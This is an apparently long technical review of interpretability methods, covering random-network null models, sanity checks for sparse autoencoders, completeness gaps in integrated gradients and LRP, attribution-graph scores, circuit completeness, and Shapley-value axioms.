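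The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, an open language model, on their names. Other researchers had used this analysis as evidence of an internal world map. The null models kept Pythia's learned word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference between the trained and null models was far beyond chance. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, much of the geographic information already in the embeddings would have seemed to come from the trained layers.

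The words in a review are enough to predict its tone fairly well, so a random network is a strong baseline for sentiment. The sentiment result therefore does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, and suggests a comparison with a task whose answer cannot be read linearly from the tokens.

### Choosing a null model

A fully random network is one possible null model. The others keep more of what the trained model learned, so they test narrower claims.

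| Null model | What it keeps | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Whether training contributed to the result at all |
| Random weights in one block | Everything the other blocks learned | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Whether the result depends on particular neurons |
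| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | Whether the activations are related to the label |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and early learning | Whether later training produced the result |

A poorly chosen null model can make the test meaningless. The probe on the random BERT would probably pass a shuffled-label test, because a random network's activations are related to the sentiment of the words. Rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy an ordinary linear probe can reach. If Q is the rotation, h the activation vector and w the probe's weights, then w·h = (Qw)·(Qh), so the weights Qw work equally well on the rotated activations. Rotation is useful for testing a claim that one particular neuron represents a concept, because it mixes the neurons together.

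Most of these comparisons take little compute. Rotation, shuffled labels and randomization of one block don't require retraining the language model, and several take at most one forward pass. The main exceptions are analyses that train a large second network, such as an SAE.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, a version with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and a version randomized in the same way except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that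 no token had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each sparse autoencoder with automated interpretability, which uses a language model in place of a human reader. The language model receives texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. It then receives new texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature activates on the marked tokens.

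On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The SAE also reconstructed the activations of both versions roughly equally well. The gap was wider for small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Random weights with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did, so a null model with weights on the wrong scale can be too weak a baseline.

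Sparse structure can pass through random layers. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same sparse list with new directions, and an SAE can still find it. Text already has such structure, since any given word is absent from most positions. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

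Features from the trained and random models differed even where their scores did not. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low, so most of their features probably responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, however, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

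SAE researchers mostly replied that the scoring was at fault. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe, because "fires on this word" is a simple rule. Random networks have plenty of these features, so their average score is high. Another commenter would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. According to a third commenter, the SAE researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them.

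The thread also quotes Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, which had already included a test on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's team found many single-token features and could not make much sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues mention that automated scores did separate the trained model from the random one in that study, and that SAEs on models of chess games extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned, so their conclusion is compatible with these replies. They also changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that identifies the metrics as the problem.

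### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations for which they knew the correct features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched how the activations were built.

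They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x is the activation, x̂ the SAE's version of it, and E an average over the data. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the SAE.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of these features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9%. The problem was therefore solvable, and the other SAEs had reconstructed the data in a different way.

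In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The skewed frequencies account for much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered, because the most frequent 8% of features make up slightly more than half of all activations in the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used. An SAE can therefore rebuild most of the data while missing nearly every rare feature. This is a weakness for safety work because a model may only rarely activate a feature connected with deception or sabotage.

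The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text. TopK again did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, but its advantage did not carry over to a real language model. There, TopK SAEs with randomized parts came about as close to the performance of their fully trained version as other types of SAE did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success came from the simplified setup. The synthetic experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

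### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
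- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, and training can change them only as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance, they used three measures. The first was an interpretability score similar to the one Heap and colleagues used. The second, sparse probing, picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and reports the accuracy of a probe that uses only that feature. The third, causal editing, replaces feature values for one word with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". The score is higher when the edit changes the intended fact, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

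The headline results are close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each measure, however, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The averages over three seeds for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
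|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen encoder was also much less interpretable, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The word "match" in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong for most of the baselines. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the gaps are larger than they look. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, and its improvement over guessing was only about 60% of the trained SAE's.

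The soft-frozen decoder, which scores best on interpretability and causal editing, is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than one in 10³¹⁵ that any of its directions could match a given feature exactly. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder has a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and at 0.95, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64. The freedom to move therefore explains at most part of the result.

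Causal editing can give a failed baseline nearly the same score as a trained SAE. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and scored exactly 0.5 on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The measure averages success at changing the intended fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At this layer and at layer 19 of Gemma, every trained SAE scored between 0.51 and 0.53, which left the measure almost no room to show a difference.

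### What a high baseline score discredits

When a random network scores high, a trained network's score is weaker evidence about its features. If the two networks score the same, the score is no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but it isn't evidence against the feature either. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, trained and random models had similar scores but different features, and measuring entropy revealed the difference.

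The metric may also be working correctly. A feature that fires on the word "span" is easy to describe in any network, so a high interpretability score is accurate. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence of learned computation, which is the mismatch between measurement and claim that the dead-salmon paper warns about. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

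The two studies also support different conclusions, because Heap and colleagues randomized the language model while Korznikov and colleagues left it intact. Random directions applied to a trained model's activations pick up information that the model learned. The Gemma experiments used 73,728 directions, and some of that many will correlate with sentiment or profession by chance. A good score for a frozen decoder therefore suggests that training the dictionary's directions added little on that measure, but it isn't evidence against the claim that the model represents the concept.

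Small gaps should be checked against the noise in the metric. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two scores must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature and 0.016 for automated interpretability, so the gap of about 0.03 between the best frozen baseline and the trained SAE could be noise on sparse probing but probably not on interpretability. The comparison is rough because Chanin used another SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 features per version in a single run.

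Chanin also tested whether some of the metrics reflect how well an SAE recovers known features, using 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations. Sparse probing did reasonably well. On tasks that mixed features the SAE could and could not be expected to learn, its rank correlation with the quality of the learned directions was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the number of features the probe used. But it did not distinguish well between good SAEs. On simple tasks with 16 features per probe, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore help rank SAEs, but a high score does not establish that an SAE has learned the true features. Chanin could not run this check on automated interpretability or causal editing, because the synthetic data have no natural-language concepts.

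Another benchmark, spurious correlation removal, measures how well researchers can remove an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, by deleting features. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. No random baseline would reveal this defect. Evaluations need a positive control like this dictionary as well as a null model, because a metric that gives random features low scores can still penalize correct ones.

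Some tests clearly separate real results from random ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature from one SAE carries over to the matching feature in another SAE trained from a different seed. Its null model keeps both SAEs as they are and shuffles only the matches. In three settings with vision models, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 true pairs passed, while none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs did. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the match is real. However, the null model includes no random networks, so the result does not show that the features depend on what the vision model learned.

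Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each metric instead of a single pass or fail. This is reasonable for comparing SAE designs. But a safety investigator usually makes a narrower claim, such as that one feature tracks deception, and an average over 200 randomly chosen features is hardly relevant to that claim. The null test works for a single feature if T is that feature's score.

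The null analysis then has to repeat the search that found the feature. If an investigator picks the best of 73,728 features, it should be compared with the best of 73,728 from each null model, since the best of so many will look impressive even when all of them are random. The comparison can also depend on how many features a probe keeps. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts clinical trial outcomes from a language model's activations, the probe for one target kept 107 SAE features but 408 random directions. The paper therefore reports results for the random dictionary twice, once with the 107 most heavily weighted directions and once with all 408.

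## Completeness: whether attributions add up to the output

An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. For example, if a classifier gives "junco" 0.9 on a photograph and 0.1 on a black baseline image, the pixel scores should sum to 0.8. Checking this requires only the model under investigation, not a random network for comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call completeness a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for instance to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

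Researchers also use the word for a score that rates attribution graphs and for a property of circuits. Neither follows from the sum.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness by design. With a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x, the score for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

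where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at point α on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each term of this sum is what the method integrates for one feature. Adding up the scores therefore gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′)

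The result covers networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. The derivation doesn't assume a trained network, so the integrated gradients of a random network also satisfy completeness.

A function of one variable shows why integrated gradients uses the whole path from baseline to input. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the only feature a score of 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

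### The completeness gap

For a real network, software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and average the gradients computed at the end of each step. With 10 steps, the points in the example are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The slope is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the rest, since software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 at its corner. The result is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With 100 steps, the slope is 1 at 49 points, giving 0.98.

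The shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.02 are completeness gaps, and they come entirely from the approximation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of g′. The gap also depends on where the software takes the gradient in each step. If it used the middle of each step instead, 10 steps would give exactly 1 in this example, because five points would fall on each side of the corner.

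Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise developers to add steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Recent work on language models varies much more:

- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and compared the gaps. It settled on 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.
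- Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, attributed a language model's uncertainty, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, to the words of its prompt. For their most careful calculations, they required an average gap of at most 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. One prompt had 128 baselines, and they used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.
- *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used seven steps in a form of attribution patching. The difference it set out to measure was at most 0.10 with one to three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven.
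- *SwiftLoop* (2026) used two to four points on a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. Its rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.99 with the four-point ranking.

A few steps may be enough for a rough ranking or an average over many prompts. But *SwiftLoop* compared its rankings with another coarse result, so the correlations do not show that four points are accurate. In the introspection experiment, stopping at three steps would have produced less than half the final estimate. Hundreds of steps, followed by a check of the gap, are a safer starting point for claims about how much each word contributed. No tolerance for the gap suits every model, and Achara and colleagues describe their tolerances as choices for their own study.

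The number of steps is a compromise because each one needs another gradient calculation. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses attributions to detect texts altered to fool a classifier. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised its detection score (F1) from 0.803 to 0.839, but also increased the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

Floating-point rounding adds an error that extra steps cannot remove. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift an output score of about 20 by up to 0.06. Rounding affects both of the output scores and all the gradients used to calculate the completeness gap. If the gap stops shrinking as the steps increase, rounding is a likely cause, and the investigator should repeat the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic.

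Checking completeness in 32-bit arithmetic means running the whole calculation in 32-bit, not just the gradients. In *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026), running a Gemma-4 model's forward pass in bfloat16 and its backward pass in 32-bit gave almost the same gradients as running both in bfloat16. Those were gradients for the model's weights, but input gradients depend on the same rounded activations. Achara and colleagues also found that one calculation produced invalid numbers in float16, another 16-bit format, but valid ones in bfloat16. They switched to 32-bit arithmetic for their most careful checks.

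### Errors that leave the total unchanged

Integration errors in different features can cancel. Let F(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) − f(x₂), where f is the one-variable function from the example. At the input (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct scores are 1 and −1. The 10-step approximation gives 0.8 and −0.8. Both pairs sum to 0, so the completeness gap is zero even though each score is 20% too small in magnitude.

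The remedy is to check that individual scores stay the same as the number of steps grows. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of weather models, reports the gap together with the correlation between attributions computed with m and 2m steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image classifier's output among 16,384 paths through the network. The total was within 1% even at the lowest number of steps tested, but the paper also compared each path's contribution with its value at 512 steps. With 64 steps, the errors were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

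The completeness gap is worth measuring even when the ranking of words is stable. When Achara and colleagues repeated a calculation with different sample sizes, the rankings had a median correlation of 0.995, but the scores differed by about 16% and the median gap was 0.065, well above their limit. With an all-zero baseline, the ranking was nearly as stable, at 0.984, but the gap was 0.64 on a quantity that can only range from 0 to 1.

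Some methods make the gap zero for any number of steps. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a language model's output probability among its layers by crediting each step along the path with the actual change in the output. The sum has the form (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂), which reduces to f₃ − f₀, so a gap of zero confirms only that the arithmetic was done correctly. To get this exact sum, the method leaves out each layer's effect through later layers.

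Attributions can add up exactly to the change in output and still divide the credit in many different ways. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output changes by 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 first and then x₁ gives x₁ all the credit, because the output changes only during the second move. The attributions (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and even (100, −99) all add up to 1. A program could also give every pixel an equal share of the output difference, which would satisfy completeness for every model without showing which pixels affected the output.

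Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that different methods can satisfy completeness. Integrating along any path from baseline to input satisfies it, and so does the Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the features could change. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley method gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that completeness singles out integrated gradients only when combined with several other axioms. Impossibility theorems also limit how many desirable properties a method can have at once.

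Attributions can satisfy completeness even with a badly chosen baseline, because completeness refers to whatever baseline the researcher supplies. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. An output near zero isn't enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" falls to zero. If this picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant could contain traces of the microscope.

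Achara and colleagues measured how much a baseline can distort the difference that attributions are meant to explain. They wrote fictional medical cases in two versions, with and without a decisive test result, and used the shorter version as the baseline. To compare the prompts word by word, they had to fit the baseline to the length and word positions of the longer version. In one case, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the fitted baseline. The attributions added up to this rise with an error of about 0.00001, although the real change was about 180 times larger and in the opposite direction. In the other three cases, fitting the baseline changed the difference in uncertainty by 0.20 to 0.54.

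The choice of baseline also changed which words appeared to matter in that case. With ordinary training prompts as baselines, the test result received 2% of the total attribution magnitude, and its highest-scoring token ranked 44th in the prompt. With the fitted baseline, the test result received 53%, and one of its tokens ranked first. Both calculations passed the numerical checks. Achara and colleagues recommend running the model on the baseline before and after fitting it, which reveals a shift like this without computing attributions.

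### Conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP's conservation rule splits each neuron's relevance, its part of the output score, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The shares for each neuron add up to 1, so the input scores sum to the output itself, with no explicit baseline.

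In practice, some relevance is lost. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives them 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Epsilon-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a near-zero number. With a constant of 0.5, which is larger than usual, the inputs get 2.4 and −0.8, so 0.4 of the relevance is lost. A bias term in the neuron also receives some of the relevance if the rule counts it as a contribution.

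Transformers cause a larger problem because they contain layers that are not simple weighted sums. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. As a result, the attributions from gradient times input, which is equivalent to epsilon-LRP on ReLU networks without biases, add up to zero across this layer whatever its output is. For example, the inputs 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Any other pair with the larger number first would give the same outputs, so the gradient is zero and both inputs get an attribution of zero.

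The usual fix is to hold the denominator at its current value. The first output is then 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the inputs contribute 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value of 1.

Attention multiplies the information at each position by the weight the model gives that position, and both depend on the input. For a product such as x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each factor a score of 1, so the scores total 2 although the output is 1. The softmax function that produces attention weights makes the error harder to predict, but the cause is similar. Treating the weights as constants turns attention into a weighted sum, so the contributions again add up to the output.

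These rules restore the sum by simplifying the model. Integrated gradients doesn't need them because its derivation applies to the whole network. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) state that in graphs of Qwen-3 models, the effect of one feature on another is exact when the model's attention patterns and normalization denominators are held fixed, so the calculation ignores any influence on them.

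### Small denominators in attribution graphs

The edge values in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues add up because the graphs use the same two simplifications. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built similar graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator, and measured how well the sum held for 86 features. They calculated the relative error as

δ = |ΣA − (h − b)| / |h − b|

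where h is the feature's preactivation (its total input before the activation function is applied), b the part that comes from constants such as biases, and ΣA the sum of the contributions in the graph.

The error δ would be zero with exact arithmetic and every contribution included. The graphs leave out contributions smaller than 0.001 because there are so many of them. The error averaged 7.9% for features that process the image and 5.1% for features that process the text prompt, but it reached nearly 30% in both groups. Rounding contributed little, since switching four of the graphs from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic changed δ by at most 0.35 percentage points.

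Mazur and colleagues attribute the wide range to the denominator, which is the quantity to explain. For image features, the median missing amount was 3.1 and the median quantity to explain was about 50, an error of 6%. If the quantity to explain were 10.7, the same missing amount would give an error of 29%. A large percentage can therefore mean that the feature was weakly active rather than that the graph left out an unusual amount.

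An absolute tolerance has the opposite weakness. In the medical case where uncertainty rose by 0.003 over the fitted baseline, a gap of 0.01 would have met Achara and colleagues' limit for the average gap, even though it was almost four times the rise being explained. Reporting the gap, the output difference and their ratio together avoids both problems.

The error can also fall by accident. Suppose the contributions add up to 2 more than they should, and the researchers then prune a contribution of 2. The error δ drops to zero, but the graph now explains less. Mazur and colleagues saw pruning reduce the error for some features and warn that this does not mean better coverage. On average, though, pruning raised the error, to 12.4% for image features and 9.1% for text features.

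### Graph completeness and replacement scores

An attribution graph can add up exactly and still explain little, because the sum includes the error nodes. The total would be correct even if the transcoders had learned nothing. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs for text features, named features contributed 84% of the quantity being explained and error nodes contributed 3.5%. For image features, the figures were 46% and 30%. They conclude that a graph for an image feature accounts for roughly half of what it is meant to explain.

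Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that measure this coverage across a whole graph. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define them as follows:

- The graph completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or token embeddings and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
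- The graph replacement score is the share of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass only through features.

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from feature A and 20% from an error node, and A gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.8, so the graph completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the influence traces back to the token through A, so the replacement score is 0.4. The replacement score is stricter because it excludes every path that contains an error node.

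Der and colleagues calculated both scores for 300 conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared an ordinary SAE, one trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, and a nested SAE that combines the two. The turn-averaged SAE scored lowest on both measures. The nested SAE scored highest on both, even though its reconstruction error for single tokens was slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162).

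Both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, but the edges became worse at predicting the effect of perturbing a feature. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, which would raise the scores, but they did not test this. Mazur and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their text graphs left less unexplained than their image graphs, but had a lower average rank correlation with the measured effects of removing features (0.55 against 0.68). A high score means that few error nodes are involved, but interventions are still needed to test whether the features have the effects the graph assigns them.

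### Completeness of a circuit

Wang and colleagues (2023) used the word differently when they described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if it also responds like the full model when researchers disable parts of it. In symbols, with C for the circuit, M for the full model and F for performance on the task,

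|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.

Backup components can make a faithful circuit incomplete. If a circuit contains component A but not its backup B, disabling A breaks the circuit, while the full model still succeeds through B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such a pair as an OR gate and proposes a method to distinguish it from AND gates, which need both components, and ADDER gates, where the contributions add up.

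This property does not show whether attribution scores sum to the output, and it is much harder to verify. A circuit with 26 components has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible sets K, so researchers can test only some of them. The missing components matter in a safety investigation because the model could still produce a harmful behaviour through B after someone disabled A to stop it.

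## Other axioms and the impossibility results

Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so researchers combine it with axioms about how a method should divide that total. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because none of the experiments they considered could tell whether a strange attribution came from the method, from a misbehaving model or from the altered inputs. The main axioms besides completeness are:

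| Axiom | Requirement | A method that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score | Plain gradient, guided backpropagation |
| Dummy (null player) | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | SHAP with conditional expectations |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | LRP |
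| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores | Absolute value of the gradient |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline get equal scores | Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order |

Absolute gradients violate linearity because they give x a score of 1 in both the model x and the model −x, although the sum of the two models is always zero. For guided backpropagation and LRP, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks:

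f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the features scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. LRP, if the constants receive no relevance, gives 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero in f, even though raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The gradient that reaches x₂ is negative, and the method discards negative gradients.

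Implementation invariance makes sense only for scores on input features. A method that scores internal components has to depend on the implementation, since two networks can compute the same function with different parts.

### Shapley values and absent features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the set S take part. Player i's share is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the players could arrive, where S contains those who arrive before i. For a model, the players are features and the payoff is the output.

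Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every v. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. In a game that pays 1 if every member of a group T is present and 0 otherwise, players outside T get nothing by the dummy axiom, and each member gets 1/|T| by symmetry and completeness. Every v is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares.

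Lundberg and Lee brought this result to machine learning in 2017 with SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. They claimed that symmetry was redundant because it followed from another axiom, consistency, which says that if a feature contributes at least as much to every set of features in one model as in another, it should score at least as high in the first model. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to this claim. For instance, changing the features in a fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output is consistent, but it gives one feature all the credit for x₁x₂. Uniqueness holds if symmetry is kept as an axiom.

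A more serious difficulty is that the uniqueness theorem assumes a value function v, which a model does not supply. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose how to compute the output when features are absent. One option is to replace absent features with their baseline values. Another, the conditional expectation, averages the model's output over the data that match the input on the features that are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that these choices give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning.

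In one of their examples, almost all the data are split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a tiny share is at (5, 5). The model outputs y² and ignores x. Its average output is about 2.5, and its output at (5, 5) is 25. Since either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies the rare point, including either feature raises v from about 2.5 to 25. The two features therefore share the increase of 22.5 equally, and x gets 11.25 although the model never uses it. This violates the dummy axiom for the model, although the axiom still holds for v.

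Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional expectations gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, while the baseline version gave them zero. A fairness auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a feature its developers excluded.

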